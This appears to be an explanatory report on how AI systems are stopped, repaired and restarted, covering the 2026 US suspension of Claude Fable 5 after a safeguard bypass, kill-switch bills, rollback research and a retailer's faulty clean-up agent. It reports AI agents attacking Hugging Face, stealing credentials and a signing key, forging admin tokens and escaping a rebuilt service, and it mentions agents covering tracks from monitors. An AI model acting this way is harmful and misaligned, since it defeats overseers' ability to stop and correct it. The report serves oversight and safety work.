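Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

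The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. US Eastern time. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was withdrawing both models from all customers. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

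Ninety minutes is fast for withdrawing a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people, but it would be slow for stopping one faulty agent.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a stop was needed. The order's letter gave no specific reason, and the government has published neither the order nor its legal basis. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports only that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

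Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, the withdrawal removed a popular product but left the ability that had prompted the order available in other models. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses like this one would essentially halt all new releases. Its evidence about this bypass is strong, but the company ran the tests itself, and the government may have had concerns it didn't disclose.

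Access came back in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

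The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published commitments include giving officials earlier access to some new models and telling them quickly about serious bypasses. It is therefore unclear how much the decision depended on the repair and how much on the wider agreement.

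The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI delayed the general release under protest. Holding back a model before release disrupts far fewer people than withdrawing one already in use, because businesses haven't yet built anything on it.

### What a selective stop needs

The order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. A provider can cut off a particular group of users only if it has already recorded the information needed to identify them.

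Even a nationality check that was right 99% of the time would have left some foreign nationals with access. If a provider had a million users, 300,000 of them foreign nationals, the check would wrongly bar 7,000 citizens and miss 3,000 foreign nationals. Leaving those 3,000 with access would still violate an order that bars every foreign national, so a cautious company might withdraw the model anyway.

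*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. A drawback of such controls is that the provider would have to collect identity documents even from people who only want help with a spreadsheet. A short list of known organisations is easier to manage, which may be one reason Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5.

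The account, the agent and the run are more useful selectors for ordinary incidents. A shared provider account causes the same trouble as a shared database key, so before an incident the retailer should ask the provider whether it can suspend each agent separately.

Customers also need a plan for losing access to a model that is working properly. If a retailer's agents were running on Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, their calls would have started to fail. The agents could have kept working if the retailer's harness could switch them to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that remained available. Customers who also want protection against losing a whole provider need a fallback model from a second one.

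However, if the provider withdraws a model because agents running on it are causing harm, the harness may automatically give the same job to another model, just as the hosting platform restarted the retailer's clean-up on a second machine. The harness should therefore switch automatically only after an outage, not after a suspension for safety reasons, and the provider would have to send a message that distinguishes the two. The retailer should also test the second model on the real job beforehand, because it may merge records differently or respond differently to a request to stop.

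### Seven binding duties among forty instruments

The June order rested on export controls, not on a law about stopping AI. Few such laws exist. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in seven. None of the 40 fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

A count of legal instruments gives little information about how many systems each one covers. It also leaves out the general powers that governments may use instead, as the Commerce Department did. But it does support Perez's complaint that lawmakers think of stopping as a device rather than a procedure. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services.

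The best-known stop clause, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The retailer's clean-up probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked the retailer's job applicants would.

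The clause doesn't apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Perez objects that the requirement doesn't settle the hard questions, including who may stop a system, when they may do so and who is accountable if nobody does. The requirement also doesn't define "safe state". Someone reading it carelessly might accept a button that ends the harness while the mail server keeps sending confirmations. A regulator could reject that button on the grounds that the system isn't in a safe state, but a developer would need a more precise standard to know in advance what to build.

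### What American lawmakers have proposed

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. An executive order in June 2026 recognised the risks of AI agents, but did not say who may order a halt. At the end of November, the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Require large providers to be able to shut down models, and let the federal government order it | Introduced in July, not enacted |
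| Senate bill S. 5417 | One of several recent proposals on AI kill switches | Not enacted |
| California's executive order | Seek recommendations, including on a kill switch | Issued in September, with no shutdown duty for companies |
| California's recommendations | Give the state emergency power to order a shutdown | Published in November, not enacted |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first of these in the U.S. House on 23 July. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from 23 November, says the California and federal shutdown proposals were not yet law. Feldgoise and colleagues mention S. 5417 alongside Lieu's bill and legislation from Representative Thomas Kean.

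The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover companies that sell access to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if they earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

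The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these actions after a "covered incident". The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that an incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders action in proportion to the incident.
3. The company carries it out, preserves the model's weights and records, notifies users where practicable and confirms that it has complied.
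4. Officials verify this themselves, for instance with an audit or an inspection.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must keep complying in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The fourth step is a strength because a provider's own confirmation can be as incomplete as a "key revoked" message. The bill also directs officials to consider gentler measures, such as throttling a model or moving its users to an earlier version, which would have helped Fable 5's customers in June.

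The bill's weak point is its definition of a covered incident. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also includes any case, however little harm results, where a system conceals an action from a monitor or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Some of the attempts to cover tracks that METR documented might qualify. An order would have to be proportionate, but companies could not easily predict when they would receive one.

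The definition might also exclude the attack on Hugging Face. It applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could reply that the attack took place outside the test. But most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, and the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others, so an order might have covered only the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

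The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, though many people took the bill as a response to it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as giving the government authority over incidents of this kind. The early date may explain why the bill fits the attack poorly. Lawmakers could fix that by limiting the exception to tests that stay inside their boundaries.

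The bill also wouldn't clearly have authorised the June order against Anthropic, when officials had a report of a bypass but no known harm. It wouldn't repeal the powers behind that order, so a future government could still use those older, less transparent powers instead.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his executive order of 18 September 2026 revives parts of that bill. The order asks experts to consider a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), but creates no new duty to install one.

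The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Companies would have to develop shutdown protocols and have them verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would use this power when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system themselves (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). The recommendations would also cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, while the federal bill allows 15 days.

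From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". In the week the recommendations appeared, California's attorney general used existing powers to act on the July incident, suing OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but this one came four months too late to stop the attack.

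### What 1,213 incidents can show

Perez also examined how often people stop harmful AI systems in practice. He started with about 1,400 recorded incidents and had two language models from different companies classify each one independently, using rules he had fixed in advance. After exclusions, 1,213 incidents remained, and in roughly 80% of them the analysis did not find that anyone had stopped the system.

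Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the analysis found that the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal authority or an institution that could act. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly the technical ability to stop.

A stop that works before any harm occurs usually produces no incident report, so the 80% does not measure how often stop mechanisms fail. Suppose 1,000 runs go wrong and people stop 900 of them before they do damage. The other 100 become recorded incidents, and people stop 20 of those late. An incident database would show no stop in 80% of cases, although people had stopped 92% of the faulty runs.

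The classifications also have limits. Two models can miss the same things, and neither can find a stop that the incident report leaves out, such as a shutdown a week after the report was written. The finding about what was missing is more useful than the headline figure, but it depends more on judgement because the models had to infer what could have happened.

### Whether governments should be able to order a shutdown

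One argument for giving governments the power to stop an agent is that a needless stop hurts the company, while a missed one often harms somebody else. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies' incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial. A government can also order several owners to act at once, which matters when an agent has spread across companies that don't normally work together.

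When they announced the bill, its sponsors called for clear federal authority over rogue models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, despite its dispute over the June order. It wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June case supports this position because the government already had the power to remove a model worldwide in an evening, but no published rules for using that power or correcting a mistake.

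Written rules wouldn't eliminate mistakes. Under the House bill, a company that asked for reconsideration at the deadline could wait a week for its first answer while its model stayed offline. At the earlier figure of $5 million an hour, a mistaken withdrawal would cost customers $840 million over that week. Requiring officials to try the narrowest adequate stop first would reduce this cost considerably. It would also be sensible for emergency orders to expire after a few days unless officials renew them with evidence, so that a mistaken order ends without the company having to win an appeal.

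Bureau of AI raises a different objection, that an emergency power is of little use if nobody has defined what triggers it or tested the shutdown. DW notes that the federal bill would still depend on companies' cooperation, because officials don't operate the models. During July's attack, officials would not have known whom to order to shut down "the responsible model", because nobody yet knew whose agents were involved.

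Colgan and colleagues make the related criticism that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Perez's finding about AI agents supports this criticism, since legal authority can't supply a missing technical control. He would require companies to maintain a working stop at each place where people can halt an agentic system, and would give supervisors access to the evidence they need to decide. He also wants fallbacks for when the stop fails.

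The most practical answer to these objections is California's recommendation that developers of large AI systems be required to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A regulator could test this with an unannounced drill on a model with test users, then check independently for copies that are still running. The drill would reveal a forgotten checkpoint like the one OpenAI found on 29 July, and the regulator would not have to wait for an emergency or a dispute about whether there was one.

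## After the stop: safe state, repair and restart

Even a stop that has worked in drills can cause harm if it interrupts a task partway through. Suppose records 4417 and 2093 belong to the same person, and the engineer revokes the agent's database key while it is merging them, after it has copied the order history to 2093 but before it has deleted 4417. The same orders now appear under two customer numbers. At six in the morning, another program adds up each customer's orders and issues loyalty vouchers, so the retailer issues vouchers twice for the same orders, which would not have happened if the agent had run for another second.

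The engineer needs to bring the whole system to a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm and people can inspect it. Here that means stopping the agent, holding back the voucher program and repairing the half-finished merge.

*UndoBench* gives some idea of how much timing matters. It introduced faults into four kinds of job, such as changing a database's structure, and measured how often two commercial models still finished correctly. The percentages cover only attempts where the model could do the job when no fault was introduced.

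| When the fault struck | Agent retries | Agent checks what changed, then retries |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation arrived | 43% | 75% |

When the fault came partway through a job, all the successes were in one of the four jobs. In another, a leftover lock file blocked further work, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it, so knowing what had gone wrong wasn't enough to fix it. The faults were simulated and covered only four jobs, but revoking an agent's key can leave the same kind of half-finished change.

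### Cutting the power, now or in a moment

Machine builders have long had to choose how abruptly to stop something. The standard EN 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines briefly. They translate fairly well to agents:

| Category | For a machine | For the clean-up agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
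| 0 | Cut power at once | Revoke its keys and close its network routes at once | May leave a merge half finished |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut power | Refuse new merges, finish or undo the current one, then revoke its keys | Allows a little more activity |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep power on | Pause the harness and leave the keys valid | Anything holding the keys can still act |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency, but category 2 is only for changing a machine's operating mode. The same rule makes sense for agents. Pausing the clean-up is fine while somebody changes its instructions or examines a doubtful alert. Once the engineer decides the danger is real, she should revoke the keys.

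A controlled stop (category 1) suits most faults in the clean-up, since finishing a merge takes seconds and the agent causes only four side effects a minute. An immediate stop (category 0) is better if the agent is using a stolen key or deleting a database, because each further action could do more harm than leaving one half-finished. A controlled stop also needs a deadline. In the industrial robot described in *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors brake the machine and the controller cuts their power after about one second.

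The retailer can mostly avoid this choice by making the copying and the deletion one *transaction*, a group of changes that the database either completes together or cancels together. An immediate stop then can't leave a merge half finished. But a transaction can't include an email, because the database can't cancel an email once it has been sent.

### Undo, compensate or accept

*Revisable by Design* divides changes into those that people can reverse exactly, those they can only compensate for, and those that are final. A wrong merge is reversible if the retailer saved both records beforehand. A duplicate voucher that a customer has already spent is compensable, because the retailer can absorb the cost or deduct it from the customer's next voucher. An email that tells a woman what her husband ordered is final, because an apology may help but can't undo the disclosure.

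A reversible change can become harder to undo while the engineer is working, because restoring the old version would also erase anything customers have changed since.

Waghmare and Sufi tested two ways to undo an agent's edits to text files without losing later work. The first restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. This protected a colleague's later work but left the agent's mistake in place. The second, more useful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. If the agent and the colleague had edited separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to resolve. The tests covered only four small files and no simultaneous edits, but the retailer could apply the same comparison to each field of a customer record.

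The order of repairs also matters. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that track it. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a stack of the actions taken. To undo a wrong merge in reverse order, the engineer would recreate record 4417 with its orders before removing the copied orders from record 2093. If the engineer removed the copies first and the repair then failed, neither record would contain the orders.

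### Changes that wait, and backups out of reach

It's easier to discard a change that hasn't taken effect than to reverse one that has. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The program makes the agent's file changes in a private copy and holds the agent's messages in an outbox. When the task ends, it checks the pending changes together, then either applies the file changes and releases the messages, or discards everything.

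Chen and colleagues ran 15 trials based on five scripted failures. Discarding the changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the job could continue correctly every time. Restoring files with Git, a common version-tracking tool, left a median of 73 differences, and the job could not continue in any trial. With a more thorough Git clean-up, the job could continue in 12 of the 15 trials.

If a crash interrupts a command, Cordon leaves the task for a person to review, because it can't determine how far the command got. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

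These results are promising, but the team chose the failures itself, and Cordon can discard only changes that pass through it. More broadly, *Always-On Agents* found that researchers had described many rollback mechanisms but almost never measured whether they worked.

The retailer could build a simpler version for its clean-up. The agent would write proposed merges to a separate table, and an ordinary program would apply them after somebody approved them in the morning. Stopping the agent at night would then leave the real records untouched. This wouldn't suit an agent that repairs a website, because its repairs have to take effect immediately.

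The harness can save a snapshot before those changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, when the system failed to save a snapshot, it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

The agent must not be able to delete these copies. The retailer should keep them in a separate account that none of the agent's keys can open, and block anyone from deleting them for a fixed period. It should also restore a sample regularly, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

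### One recovery in order

Return to the night when the engineer needed 30 minutes to decide. The agent has made 72 wrong merges and left another half finished, and 82 emails have gone out. A sensible recovery would go like this:

1. The engineer revokes both keys and checks the database and mail server for any later changes.
2. She holds the voucher program and anything else that uses the affected records.
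3. She copies the logs, the agent's instructions and the current state of the records to separate storage.
4. She lists the merges from the database's log, not from the agent's own summary.
5. She compares each record with its saved version. Suppose customers have since edited five of them. She sets those aside to repair by hand.
6. She tests the repair on a copy of the database, then applies it to the other 67. For the half-finished merge, she only has to remove the copied orders, because the original record still exists.
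7. She checks that every order appears once and that the customers' own edits are still there.
8. A colleague contacts the people whose details went to a relative, and finds out whether the retailer must report a data breach.
9. She releases the voucher program and leaves the agent off.

The seventh step needs both checks. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the new row.

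### Cleaning up without destroying the evidence

Wiping a sandbox removes whatever the agent left there, along with much of what could explain its behaviour. Before wiping one, the engineer should save its disk, the list of running programs and, if possible, the contents of memory, which disappear when the machine shuts down. She also needs the exact model version, the prompt, the permission rules, the queued work and a list of the keys that were valid at the time. If the sandbox is still causing harm, she should cut its network connections before copying it.

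In OpenAI's incident, the agents had stored files, including stolen credentials, in a public account outside the company. Leaving the files there was dangerous, but they were also evidence, so OpenAI used a controlled process to preserve them and then remove them. The files helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations. Making that connection might have taken longer if OpenAI had simply deleted them.

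Leftover material can also help other agents. On 19 July, agents in a separate test regained administrator access using a signing key stored in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. Staff should therefore copy evidence to storage that no agent can reach, then remove the original.

Saving evidence doesn't help until somebody studies it. The storage that OpenAI preserved on 5 July probably contained the agents' messages, but the company brought a rebuilt service online less than six hours after opening the incident, before the leaders in charge understood those messages.

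### What has to be true before a restart

Some large electric motors have a switch that opens when the power fails and stays open until a person resets it, so the motor can't start by itself when the power returns. Agents need something similar, as the retailer learned when its hosting platform restarted the clean-up on another machine. Five conditions make a reasonable minimum for switching an agent back on. OpenAI's restart of 7 July shows what can go wrong with each:

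| Condition | At the retailer | At OpenAI in early July |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has identified the cause | The agent took a shared phone number as proof of identity | Staff knew of several software flaws but not what the message board meant |
| Someone has tested the fix | The new rule handles the 73 faulty merges and 500 correct ones on a copy | Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt Artifactory failed, but one succeeded on 8 July |
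| Old credentials no longer work | The database and mail server refuse the old keys | Staff revoked the old credentials, but agents obtained new tokens on 9 July, valid for a year |
| Limits are tighter | The agent stops after 20 merges, and its emails wait for approval | Artifactory accepted fewer kinds of request but still had internet access |
| A named person approves | The operations manager signs off | OpenAI has not named who approved the restart |

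Finding the cause often means looking well before the visible failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections, the original error typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure appeared much later. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

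An AI model did this analysis and people haven't yet checked a sample, so the exact split is uncertain. The runs were also simpler than the retailer's case because none of them changed an outside system. Still, the finding explains why restarting from a saved point isn't a repair in itself. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to address this by restoring the agent and its environment together while keeping information from the failed attempts.

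Anyone replacing credentials also has to replace the keys that create other credentials. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole Artifactory's token-signing key and used it to forge an administrator's token. Cancelling only that token would have achieved little, because the agents could have forged another.

OpenAI was more cautious after the second shutdown. It now decides separately whether to restart each workload, instead of switching everything back on together, and applies restrictions on the environment, network and prompts, as well as monitoring and review. If a workload misbehaves after returning alone, staff have fewer agents to stop and fewer possible causes to investigate. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not return automatically. Anthropic's withdrawn models also came back in stages. OpenAI lists the kinds of safeguard each workload needs, but not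 the results required before a workload can return, so outsiders can't judge how strict the process is.

Han and Boyle argue that "stopping needs less evidence than restarting". They propose giving different people the right to restrict a system and the right to restore it. A limited stop could take effect at once and be open to review afterwards, while a restart would need new evidence and independent approval. At the retailer, the engineer could stop the clean-up on a suspicion, but the developer under pressure to finish it couldn't restart it alone. Han and Boyle would also reject approvals given before the stop and check that the system can still be stopped again.

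### Carrying on without the agent

All this takes time, and an organisation that can't work without its agent will be tempted to skip steps or not to stop the agent at all. Han and Boyle include continued service in their definition of control, under which people keep control only while some authorised measure holds the risk of a specified harm below a ceiling and useful service above a floor. Shutting everything down would meet any risk ceiling, but it wouldn't meet a service floor above zero.

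The clean-up can wait until morning, but suppose another of the retailer's agents handles customer returns. Halting it for a day would cost $8,000 in lost sales and complaints, and letting a real fault continue would cause $20,000 of damage. If stopping prevents all that damage, it makes financial sense when the chance of a real fault is above 40% ($8,000/$20,000). If staff can handle urgent returns by hand and cut the cost of a halt to $1,000, the threshold falls to 5%. An alert with an 8% chance of being real, like those in the earlier monitoring example, would then justify a stop.

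The fallback needs its own logins, so revoking the agent's keys doesn't lock out the staff. It should also work without AI, in case the model is the problem. An ordinary program could approve returns that meet simple rules and queue the rest for people.

The retailer should find out how long the fallback can last. Suppose 100 returns arrive each hour. If the program handles 40 and two clerks handle 20 each, the queue grows by 20 an hour. After an eight-hour halt, 160 customers are waiting, and the same two clerks would need four hours to clear them even if no new returns reached them. Running the returns desk on the fallback for one day every few months would test those estimates and keep the clerks in practice.
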